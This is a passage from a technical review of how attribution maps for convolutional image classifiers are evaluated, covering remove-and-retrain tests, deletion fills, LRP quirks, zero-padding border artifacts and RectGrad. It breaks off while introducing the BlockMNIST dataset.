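The main objection to pixel flipping is that photographs with blacked-out pixels are unlike anything in the training data. A fall in the class score might mean that the replaced pixels were important, or only that the network responds erratically to such images. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, give this reason for using remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test proposed by Sara Hooker and others. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, it should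 not respond erratically to them. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels carried information about the class.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, trained three networks for each fraction and method, and calculated the area under the accuracy curve. They also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain (KAR), which replaces the lowest-ranked pixels and measures the area above the curve. Lower is better in both columns.

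| Ranking | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image. RectGrad, Kim and colleagues' own method, passes the gradient back only through units where activation times gradient exceeds a threshold.

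The gaps in the ROAR column are very small. The best method beats a random ranking by 0.0177 (about 1.8 percentage points of average accuracy) and gradient × input by 0.0023. The gradient map does slightly worse than random. The table gives no spread across the three networks, so the smaller differences could be chance. The best method has a larger advantage in the KAR column, but the researchers were testing their own method in both columns.

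They also thresholded the competing maps to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's. In their visual comparison, they used the 95th percentile as the cut-off. If they used the same cut-off here, each competing map ranked only 5% of the pixels, so even the smallest fraction tested, 10%, had to include tied pixels. RectGrad's maps are sparse too, so it is hard to say which methods this helped.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network classifies birds by a photographer's mark in the corner, and a faithful map ranks the mark first. ROAR erases the mark and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the birds and may be just as accurate, in which case the faithful map scores badly. ROAR tests whether the remaining pixels are enough for *some* network, not which pixels the original network used. The holes can also reveal the class, since a grey hole in the shape of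 a heron still indicates a heron.

### Why different tests have different winners

Two tests of explanations can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 for a whole bird, and one explanation selects the head while another selects the wing. If a test keeps only the selected part, the head scores higher, because the probability is 0.7 for the head alone and 0.2 for the wing alone. If a test removes the selected part, the wing scores higher, because the probability falls to 0.7 without the wing (leaving the head and tail) but only to 0.85 without the head (leaving the wing and tail).

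Researchers call these two criteria sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines them alongside infidelity, which measures how well a map's scores predict the change in the output when the input changes. It focuses on cases where one criterion reverses another's ranking, and argues that the choice of criterion isn't neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and others found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly and that one metric's best method is often another's worst. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

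Some recent comparisons combine the results instead. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, using 1,000 images. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its metrics over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it hides whether a method did well with every fill or very well with one and badly with another.

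In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on whether the fill for the deleted regions was noise, a single value, local content or an altered frequency spectrum.

Picard and colleagues explain the problem using linear models. Take f = x₁ + 3x₂ and the image (6, 1). Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so this test favours gradient × input, which gives (6, 3). If the test instead adds noise of size ξ to a pixel, the output changes by ξ for the first pixel and 3ξ for the second, whatever the pixel values, so the test favours the gradient, which gives (1, 3). Their proofs for linear models show that a zero fill favours gradient × input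 and Integrated Gradients, and that uniform noise favours the gradient map and SmoothGrad.

An attribution method and the deletion test used to evaluate it can also miss the same region. VGG-16's usual preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, so filling pixels with zero paints them that colour. If a photograph already has a strip of that colour along one side, the fill changes nothing there, and the test cannot show whether the network relied on the strip. Gradient × input also gives the strip a score of zero, because its preprocessed pixel values are zero. A good deletion score would therefore not be evidence that the method was right to ignore the strip.

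Picard and colleagues found insertion rankings more stable, but they don't consider this a reason to trust them. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution. The score may therefore favor whichever map gets the image out of that range fastest. With most fills, the network predicted a class confidently even when none of the photograph remained. No fill they tested both removed the information and kept the image reasonably normal. They propose generating a fill for each network, an image that drives the features in its second-to-last layer to zero, and report a better trade-off between these two aims.

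### A corner blob on wafer maps

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) give a recent example involving a corner in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns in 64×64 maps of semiconductor wafers, where each pixel is background, a working chip or a defective one. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights from layer to layer, for the fourth, a vision transformer. The table gives deletion scores for 198 images, and lower scores are better.

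| Network and method | Zero fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The vision transformer falls from a clear first place to third when the fill changes to blur. (Jia and colleagues describe it in the text as the worst under blur, but in their table Swin-Tiny is slightly worse.) They conclude that such a ranking reflects the combination of model, attribution method and fill.

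The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps had nearly the same bright blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes, whatever the wafer looked like. Their average correlation with the positions of the defects was only 0.037. The choice of layer probably contributed to this, because a standard ResNet-18 shrinks a 64×64 image to a 2×2 feature map by its last stage, so a Grad-CAM map from that stage can hardly highlight anything smaller than a quarter of the image.

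The fixed blob is good reason to distrust the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps, but the deletion scores alone don't settle whether Grad-CAM failed or the network used the corner. Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, which covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the class probability each one leaves. On the same ResNet, its maps had a deletion score of 0.091. A much better ranking of the pixels therefore existed, which suggests that Grad-CAM failed. But RISE has an advantage in this test because both cover pixels with zeros. A zero fill also can't test the extreme corners of the image, which are already zero because wafers are round. With the blurred fill, the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps had the best score of the four.

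RISE's advantage also depended on the dataset. On photographs of industrial products, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE for all three networks it was applied to.

### Settings and the form of the network

The name of a method often doesn't specify important settings. In Alber's comparisons, one of the entries for LRP combines the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, so its maps are little evidence of how LRP behaves with a single rule throughout. SmoothGrad maps change considerably with the amount of noise and with whether the user takes absolute or squared values afterwards. Alber points out that there is no clear measure for choosing such settings.

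Some attribution maps change even when all settings and predictions stay the same. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale and shift each feature map. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so a programmer can merge them into the weights of the preceding convolution without changing the network's output. Gradient maps also stay the same, because the network still computes the same function. LRP maps can change, however, because LRP works layer by layer and merging changes the layers.

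Suppose a unit computes z = x₁ − 3x₂ and the normalization layer then computes y = −2z, with a negative scale that training can produce. For the image (2, 1), z = −1 and y = 2. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, all of y's relevance goes to z, its only input. The first pixel contributed 2 to z and the second contributed −3, so the rule assigns all the relevance to the first pixel and the map is (2, 0). After merging, the unit computes y = −2x₁ + 6x₂. The contributions become −4 and 6, so the map is (0, 2). Merging has moved the relevance from the first pixel to the second, although both versions compute the same output for every image.

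Alber described the effect of such choices as an open research question in 2019. The problem also affects iNNvestigate users. The project's GitHub issues include an unfinished plan from 2020 for a module that would convert networks to a standard form for LRP ("canonization"), and a 2022 bug report about errors with batch normalization. In January 2024, a user reported negative scores on a ResNet with α = 1 and β = 0, which the rule should not produce when the output is positive.

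### Later toolkits and the state of iNNvestigate

Most of the newer toolkits are built on PyTorch, which iNNvestigate does not support. Captum offers a broad range of gradient-based and perturbation-based methods for PyTorch models. Zennit specialises in LRP and related rules. It lets users assign a rule to each type of layer and can merge batch normalization layers before the backward pass. According to its *detailed overview*, innsight is an R package that relies on torch, the R counterpart of PyTorch.

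Quantus is a library that collects many metrics for evaluating attribution maps. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses several of them, including the correlation between scores and the effects of perturbation, how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, and infidelity. A shared implementation makes results easier to reproduce, but users still have to choose the settings. That paper, for example, ranks features by absolute score and replaces them with grey. A border that the map marks as strong evidence *against* the class therefore counts as highly important, whereas a ranking by signed score would put it last.

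iNNvestigate is still available, but development has largely stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate*, the latest release, version 2.1.2, dates from October 2023, and the last change to the repository was in April 2025. A check in August 2025 found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. The repository had 61 open issues in September 2025. Version 2 requires users to switch off eager execution, TensorFlow's default way of running code, and it lacks PatternNet. Reproducing the full 2018 figure therefore requires an older version.

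None of this establishes that iNNvestigate creates bright borders. Ecosyste.ms' *albermax/innvestigate issues and pull requests* lists reports numbered from 186 to 327, and no title mentions borders or corners. The closest, "Output values are outside the image", doesn't mention a method or a position. Titles are weak evidence, since a user could have described a border artifact in other words. The README lists eight example notebooks on topics such as comparing methods, comparing networks and perturbation analysis, but describes none as demonstrating border artifacts. The tracker also records a bug in the perturbation code for colour images, which was later fixed, so anyone relying on old pixel-flipping results from the library should check which version produced them.

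## How zero padding brightens or darkens borders and corners

A convolutional network's feature maps can contain marks along the image border even before an attribution method is applied. Alsallakh and colleagues gave a network trained to find traffic lights in street scenes an image made entirely of zeros, which is identical to the padding around it. The feature maps still had lines along all four borders.

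The lines come from the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. For example, a row of five zero pixels might pass through a network in which every layer has the kernel (1, 1, 1) and a bias of 1. The first layer's output is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The second layer again puts a zero at each end, so its output is 3 at the ends (0 + 1 + 1 plus the bias) and 4 elsewhere. The third layer turns 3, 4, 4, 4, 3 into 8, 12, 13, 12, 8. The padding matched the image in the first layer, but it stayed at zero while the values beside it rose. The effect of this mismatch spreads inwards by one pixel per layer.

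In the traffic-light detector, the second layer's average feature map deviated only in the outermost ring, which was darker along the left border and brighter along the other three. The deviations grew thicker in later layers, and from the eighth layer they spread towards the middle. Similar lines remained when the feature maps were averaged over a whole test set of street scenes.

The lines also changed what the network detected. The detector scores every location for "traffic light" and for "background", and the lines raised the background score in a band near the top of the image. A clearly visible traffic light inside this band scored 7%, far below the cut-off for a detection. When the researchers shifted the scene up or down to move the light out of the band, its score was high again. They also tried images with a single traffic light in different places, and the detector missed it exactly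 where the band lay. A map that showed the band as evidence against "traffic light" would therefore have been faithful, although nothing in the photograph explains the band.

Symmetric padding fills the extra ring with a mirror image of the values just inside the border. This made the scores nearly uniform across the image, including in the former blind spot. Retraining the detector with symmetric padding raised its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 49.58% to 57% at the usual threshold for overlap between predicted and true boxes.

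### Padding that reaches only two sides

The right and bottom borders stayed difficult for the detector even with symmetric padding, because the image size made the padding uneven. This happens in layers that shrink a feature map with a stride of 2, meaning the kernel moves two pixels at a time. A row of 224 values with a zero at each end has 226 positions. A kernel of width 3 starts at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 223, where it covers positions 223 to 225 and misses the zero at position 226. With 225 values, the kernel ends on positions 225 to 227, so the layer uses the zeros at both ends.

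ResNets and MobileNets shrink their feature maps in this way five times. With 224×224 pixels, the usual image size for ImageNet, the padding takes effect only on the left and at the top in all five layers. Avoiding this requires an image width and height one greater than a multiple of 32, such as 225.

When a network trains on 224×224 images, the left and top sides of its kernels overlap the zero padding more often than the right and bottom sides do. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average kernels of several ResNets were asymmetric near the downsampling layers. Retraining on 225×225 images largely removed the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. The other four networks they tried gained between 0.30 and 0.61 percentage points.

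The extra row and column held a constant value, so they added no information. But the larger size also enlarges a ResNet's last feature map from 7×7 to 8×8, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from that. The change in the kernels is better evidence that uneven padding matters. VGG networks, which shrink their feature maps with unpadded pooling layers, had nearly symmetric kernels at both sizes.

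Uneven padding can produce an artifact on one side or in one corner instead of around the whole image. This is one possible explanation for the upper-left blob that Jia and colleagues found in their ResNet's Grad-CAM maps of semiconductor wafers, since 64×64 images also leave a standard ResNet with padding only at the top and left. Testing this would require retraining the network at a size such as 65×65.

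### Fewer paths from the corners

Border pixels also have fewer paths to the output, even in a network without biases. In the earlier row of five pixels, with the kernel (1, 1, 1) and zero padding, the middle pixel contributes to three outputs, its own and those of its two neighbours, while an end pixel contributes to only two. If the network's final output is the sum of the whole row, the pixels have 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 paths to it.

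With a second layer, a pixel's count is the sum of the counts at the positions it feeds into. This gives 2 + 3 = 5 for an end pixel, 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 for its neighbour and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for the middle, so the row becomes 5, 8, 9, 8, 5.

In two dimensions, with a 3×3 kernel of ones, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply. After two layers, a corner pixel of a 5×5 image has 5 × 5 = 25 paths, the middle pixel of a border has 5 × 9 = 45, and the centre pixel has 9 × 9 = 81. When every weight is 1 and there are no ReLU units, the gradient of the summed output with respect to a pixel equals that pixel's number of paths. The gradient map of this network is therefore less than a third as bright at the corners as at the centre for any image.

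If the image is wide enough that opposite borders don't interfere, a corner has 44% as many paths as the centre after one layer, 31% after two, 23% after three and 19% after four. Alsallakh and colleagues computed these counts for real architectures by setting all the weights to 1, and call the result a foveation map, after the fovea, the small area of the retina with the sharpest vision. The dim strip along the border is twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, because ResNet-101 has twice as many layers with kernels larger than 1×1. The strip takes up a smaller share of a larger image.

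Summing the output is a fair model of a ResNet, which averages its last feature maps before it computes the logits. VGG-16 gives each position in its last feature maps separate weights instead, so training can make up for a corner's lack of paths. Path counts are only a starting point even for a ResNet, because they treat all weights as equal and positive. (They also suggest a preference for the centre, which untrained networks do show.)

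### When the border is brighter

Negative weights can make the borders brighter than the interior. Suppose the kernel is (−1, 3, −1) and the image is a row of five ones. In the interior, the output is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. At either end, one of the −1 weights is multiplied by a padded zero, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The row becomes 2, 1, 1, 1, 2.

The corresponding 3×3 kernel, whose weights are the products of the horizontal and vertical weights, produces 4 at the corners, 2 along the borders and 1 inside. The gradient of the summed output has the same pattern, because an end pixel lowers the output of one neighbour instead of two. After two such layers without ReLU units, the row is 5, 0, 1, 0, 5, so a bright border has a dark line just inside it.

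For a uniform image with positive values, whether zero padding darkens or brightens the border depends on the weights that fall on the padding. If their sum is positive, the border is darker than the interior because it loses their positive contribution, and if the sum is negative, the border is brighter. Training sets these weights, so zero padding by itself doesn't determine whether a border or corner will be bright or dark.

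Real networks contain kernels of both types. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) recorded the values that each kernel of three ImageNet classifiers produced along the borders and in the interior. It counted a kernel as padding-aware if the two sets of values differed strongly and the border values also stood out from the most extreme interior values. The second condition excludes kernels that merely respond to outlines anywhere in the image.

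By this definition, about 2% of the kernels were padding-aware: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. A slightly looser threshold raises ResNet-50's count to 193. One kernel in ResNet-50 produced unusually low values along all four borders, and different values again at the corners. Another produced unusually high values along the left and right borders but ordinary values at the top and bottom. About three quarters of the padding-aware kernels responded to a single border.

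When the researchers replaced the zeros with reflected image content, both kernels responded to the border as they did to the rest of the image, so they had been responding to the padding and not to something that photographs tend to show near the border. A third kernel produced high values in the second row from the top. A 3×3 kernel covers no padding there, so the information must have come from an earlier layer. These high values also disappeared when the zeros were replaced.

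These effects appear differently depending on the attribution method. Grad-CAM multiplies each late feature map by a single number, its average gradient, so a Grad-CAM map can have a bright border only if the feature maps do. In a gradient map, the border's brightness depends on the paths back to the pixels and on which ReLU units are active. Gradient × input also depends on the pixel values, and RectGrad also depends on the activations inside the network. The same network can therefore have a dark border under one method and a bright border under another, even when both are calculated correctly.

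### Relevance that moves inwards

LRP handles padding differently from the gradient. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes sharing relevance among inputs in proportion to their contributions. A padded zero contributes nothing, so it receives no relevance, and the share that would otherwise go to its position goes to the real pixels under the kernel.

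Suppose all five pixels have the value 1, the kernel is (1, 1, 1), and each of the five outputs has relevance 1. An interior output passes a third of its relevance to each of three pixels. An output at either end has only two real pixels under its kernel and passes half to each.

- The end pixel receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83.
- Its neighbour receives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.17.
- The middle pixel receives 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.

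The whole row is 0.83, 1.17, 1, 1.17, 0.83. It still adds up to 5, so the total relevance is unchanged, but some has moved from each border pixel to the pixel just inside it. In two dimensions, a corner receives 0.69 and its diagonal neighbour 1.36. A shift of one pixel is hardly visible in a 224×224 image, but a shift of one position in a 7×7 feature map corresponds to 32 pixels in the image.

The result also depends on the LRP rule and on the relevance passed down from the layer above. If the logit is the sum of the five outputs, each output starts with a relevance equal to its own value instead of 1. LRP-Z then gives the same result as gradient × input.

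| Rule and starting relevance | Kernel (1, 1, 1) | Kernel (−1, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-Z, 1 for each output | 0.83, 1.17, 1, 1.17, 0.83 | 0.5, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-Z, each output's own value | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0, 1 for each output | 0.83, 1.17, 1, 1.17, 0.83 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is distributed across pixels. With the kernel (−1, 3, −1), LRP-Z can make the border either the darkest or the brightest part of the row. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the negative weights, so each output's relevance goes entirely to the pixel directly beneath it and the border doesn't stand out.

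### Masking the border

RectGrad is particularly vulnerable to bright borders in the feature maps, because it passes the gradient back only through the units with the highest product of activation and gradient. Kim and colleagues, who developed RectGrad, report that zero padding occasionally causes high activations along the border if zero is an unusual value for the layer's input. RectGrad can then send the gradient through the border instead of through the features that matter.

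In their comparisons, the threshold was usually the 98th percentile, so only 2% of the units passed. In a layer with 14×14 feature maps, that is an average of about four positions per map, and bright corners alone could fill them.

Their remedy, the "padding trick", sets the outermost ring of the gradient to zero before each backward step through a padded convolution. They say this may make attributions faint near the image border but was not a significant problem in their experiments, though they do not measure how much fainter the attributions become.

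The five-pixel row suggests that the loss could be large. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the gradient after two layers without the mask is 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. With the mask, the backward pass starts from 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and produces 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after one layer. The mask then sets the ends to zero again, and the next step produces 2, 5, 7, 5, 2. In two dimensions, the mask reduces the corner from 31% of the centre's value to 8%. In a 7×7 feature map, the outermost ring contains 24 of the 49 positions, so the mask blocks nearly half of the map.

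This toy calculation leaves out RectGrad's threshold, and real kernels have both positive and negative weights. But it shows that the mask can't separate a padding artifact from a real cue. If a classifier relied on a photographer's mark in the corner, the mask would help hide it. A clean border in a map made with the padding trick is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored the border.

### Padding as a position signal

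Padding can also provide information about position, which a convolution otherwise lacks because it applies the same weights everywhere. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains this effect for networks that generate images from noise. A pixel in a noisy image has zero probability of being exactly zero, so a patch that contains padded zeros must lie at the border, and the arrangement of the zeros shows where. This cue is less reliable inside a classifier, because ReLU units also produce many exact zeros.

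*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) measured how much position information classifiers contain. The study froze the weights of networks already trained on ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a fixed target picture, such as a ramp that brightens steadily from one side to the other or a blob in the centre. The target was the same for every photograph, so the extra layer could succeed only if the feature maps contained information about position. The table gives the rank correlation between the output and the target, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 means no relation.

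| Input to the extra layer | Horizontal ramp | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| Photograph alone, extra layer with zero padding | 0.274 | 0.205 |
| VGG-16 with its padding removed | 0.381 | 0.359 |
| VGG-16 | 0.742 | 0.814 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

The extra layer also recovered the ramp from completely black images, with correlations of 0.751 for VGG-16 and 0.987 for ResNet-152, so it didn't need cues from the scene. Deeper layers contained more position information. For the ramp, the correlation rose from 0.101 with VGG-16's first block of layers to 0.657 with its fifth.

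Removing VGG-16's padding roughly halved the correlation, but the drop may not be due only to lost position information, because the weights were trained with padding and removing it disturbs the feature maps in other ways too. The result for the photograph alone is clearer, because adding a ring of zeros to the extra layer was enough to supply some position information where there had been almost none. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that the accuracy advantage of networks with padding over those without it was largest next to the border and shrank towards the centre.

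A classifier might contain position information without using it to choose a class. To test whether ResNet-50 uses it, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues changed the padding of only the 81 padding-aware kernels from zeros to reflected content, without retraining. The average probability of "drum" fell by 9%, so the response to padding had counted in favour of that class, while the average probability of "cheetah" rose by 10%. Twenty-five classes lost more than about 7%, and twelve classes, eleven of them animals, gained that much. When the researchers made the same change to 81 randomly chosen kernels that weren't padding-aware, the probabilities of most classes hardly changed.

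The effect on predicted classes was much smaller. The predicted class changed for only 67 of the 5,000 validation photographs whose logits changed most. A map can therefore correctly show that the border contributed to a logit, even if that contribution almost never changes the predicted class.

The effects of padding can also be hard to tell apart from those of image content. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes maps of where a network's activations match a concept. Some of these maps highlight the upper corners of photographs. The researchers suspect that the corners help the network recognise outdoor scenes, possibly because sky often appears there, but they also discuss the position information that padding provides. The two explanations are compatible, since a kernel that detects sky near the top of an image needs information about where the top is.

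### Objects close to the border

The studies above mostly measured feature maps and outputs, but Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, examined gradient maps. They pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained networks to mark and identify them. When all the training digits were near the centre, moving a test digit close to the border changed the gradient map sharply, even though the whole digit was still inside the image. Networks trained on digits near the border did not show this change.

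The networks' errors followed the same pattern. Networks trained on central digits had an average loss about 16,000 times as high on digits near the border as on central ones. For networks trained on digits near the border, the loss was only about twice as high on central digits. Circular padding, which continues the image from its opposite side, removed the large differences in both the maps and the loss. The change in the maps therefore depended on both the zero padding and the lack of training digits near it.

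Szabó and Horváth also moved objects to the border in 100 ImageNet photographs. VGG-16, which is 70.8% accurate on the standard test set, classified 7% of these correctly. A version trained with circular padding reached 66%. The sample is small, and the test favours circular padding because the researchers moved the objects by shifting the whole photograph and wrapping the pixels that left one side around to the other. For a network with circular padding, the result is almost the same image. The standard network has to handle both the object's new position and the seam where the original borders now meet.

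A black strip inside the image differs from zero padding. Szabó and Horváth point out that padding is zero in every layer, whereas the values in a black region can change from one layer to the next. Strips added to the photographs themselves, like those in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), are part of the image content, and a classifier can learn them as a shortcut.

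### Other kinds of padding

Path counts give a first idea of what other types of padding do. The table uses five pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1) and a summed output. Reflect padding mirrors the image without repeating the border pixel, while symmetric padding repeats it.

| Padding | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Zeros | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 |
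| Reflect | 2, 4, 3, 4, 2 | 6, 11, 11, 11, 6 |
| Symmetric or circular | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

Removing the padding makes the imbalance worse. Reflect padding gives extra weight to the pixels just inside the border, because they appear twice under the kernel at the end of the row. With symmetric or circular padding, every pixel appears under the kernel equally often, but symmetric padding can still produce an uneven gradient if the kernel is lopsided. For the kernel (2, 1, 0), the gradient is 3 in the interior, 5 at the left end and 1 at the right end. Changing the padding can therefore remove the line of zeros but still leave a bright border.

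A network may also learn to compensate for its padding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared padding with zeros, copied border pixels, and values extrapolated from inside the image in networks that increase image resolution. Zeros were by far the worst estimate of the missing values, but the networks learned to reduce the additional error near the border to roughly the same level with all three methods. The overall error was slightly higher with zeros, perhaps because correcting for them used some of the network's capacity. *PadChannel* (Kim, 2023) kept padding but added an input channel that marks padded positions, which slightly improved ImageNet accuracy and made results more consistent.

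In *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, Gavrikov and Keuper trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different types of padding and tested them with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier chooses the wrong class. They measured how much the attacks changed each part of the image. One gradient-based attack changed the border more than the rest of the image, while a random-search attack changed it less.

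They also examined how attacks changed the maps of LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM. With zero padding, weak attacks moved the highlighted area towards the centre. With reflect padding or copied border pixels, more of the highlighted area moved to the border. Replacing the zeros therefore doesn't reliably keep highlights away from the border.

Zero padding also has practical advantages. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests without adversarial training, networks with 3×3 kernels reached 90.26% accuracy on unaltered images with zero padding and between 90.10% and 90.15% with the alternatives. A padded convolution took about 56 microseconds with zeros, 74 with copied border pixels, 77 with reflect padding and 133 with circular padding.

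## Training images with an uninformative corner or block

To rule out that a highlighted region helps predict the class, two research groups gave every training image a region with no class information and checked whether the attribution maps still highlighted it.

### Random noise in the upper-left corner

Kim and colleagues covered the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random noise, drawing each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. The patch hid about a tenth of each 32×32 image. A small network with four convolutional layers trained on these images reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on intact images. The researchers don't consider the difference significant. It could be due to chance, or the hidden corners may have held a little useful background.

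The gradient maps were consistently nonzero inside the patch across the test data. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be "untruthful".

They ask readers to look only at the inner 8×8 pixels, because the first layer has 3×3 kernels. A kernel centred on the outermost ring of the patch also covers pixels of the photograph or extends past the image border. A kernel centred on one of the inner 64 pixels covers only noise, so a score there is harder to dismiss as spillover from the photograph. But this only deals with the first layer. By the fourth convolutional layer, each unit's receptive field is 14×14 pixels, larger than the whole patch.

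The researchers then summed the absolute scores inside the patch for several methods. The sum was small for DeepLIFT and RectGrad, and larger for the gradient map, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients.

This comparison used the same patch for all images. If the noise values were also identical, the corner never varied during training, which changes what the result means. Suppose a model computes f = s + w·n + b, where s comes from the photograph and n is a noise pixel that always equals 0.5. A model with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs s, and so does a model with w = 2 and b = −1 on every training image. Unless training penalises large weights, it does not favour the first model over the second. The gradient with respect to the noise pixel is 0 in the first model and 2 in the second. Both values are correct, because raising n to 0.8 would leave the first model's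 output unchanged and increase the second's by 0.6.

Drawing new noise for each image would tend to make training reduce w, but the gradient would still correctly describe any remaining sensitivity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a highlighted corner need not contain information about the class, but not that the gradient map was wrong about the network.

### How RectGrad filters the gradient

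Kim and colleagues suggest that gradient maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if at least one unit is active at the corresponding position in every layer. Convolutions apply the same kernels everywhere, so a kernel that detects feathers will also respond to some patches of noise, and ReLU passes on any positive response. Later layers can still give these responses little weight.

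To test this, the researchers outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images. They then switched off either object or background activations in the intermediate layers, in random order, and measured how far the correct class's logit stayed above the next highest logit. Switching off object activations had the larger effect, but the feature maps seemed to retain background features about as readily as object features. The researchers based this second observation on examples and left measuring it to future work.

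RectGrad filters out the irrelevant features during the backward pass instead. If a unit has activation a and receives the gradient R from the layer above, RectGrad passes on

R if a · R > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is a percentile of the products a · R in that layer. At the input, it multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and can set negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues explain the choice of a · R with an example in which f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0), and only one unit may pass.

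| Selection criterion | Values for the four units | Unit selected |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3, 2, 1, 0 | First |
| Gradient | 1, 10, −100, 1000 | Fourth, although it is inactive |
| Absolute product | 3, 20, 100, 0 | Third, although it lowers the output |
| Product (RectGrad) | 3, 20, −100, 0 | Second |

The threshold τ has a large effect on the map. At τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as Guided Backprop multiplied by the input, with negative scores removed. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles the maps barely changed, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps τ near zero. For photographs of cabbage butterflies, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass, while thresholds above the 95th highlighted the spots on its wings.

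A dark corner under RectGrad is therefore partly a result of the setting, since a method that discards nearly everything usually discards the corner too. Thresholding the other methods' final maps doesn't fully remove this advantage, because RectGrad also filters at every hidden layer.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that RectGrad's maps do not depend on the parameters of later layers, whereas DeepLIFT's do. Those layers are where a convolutional network could most easily learn to disregard one corner, so the dark corner in RectGrad's maps may not result from the network having learned to disregard it.

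Guided Backprop has been criticized for partly reconstructing the image instead of explaining the decision. Kim and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to RectGrad. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) disputes this, grouping RectGrad with Guided Backprop, LRP and Deep Taylor as methods whose filtering makes the map resemble the input. But a full reconstruction would have reproduced the noise patch, so reconstruction alone can't explain RectGrad's dark corner.

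### A digit and a null block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two 28×28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines that is unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block, so the position of the null block varies between images.

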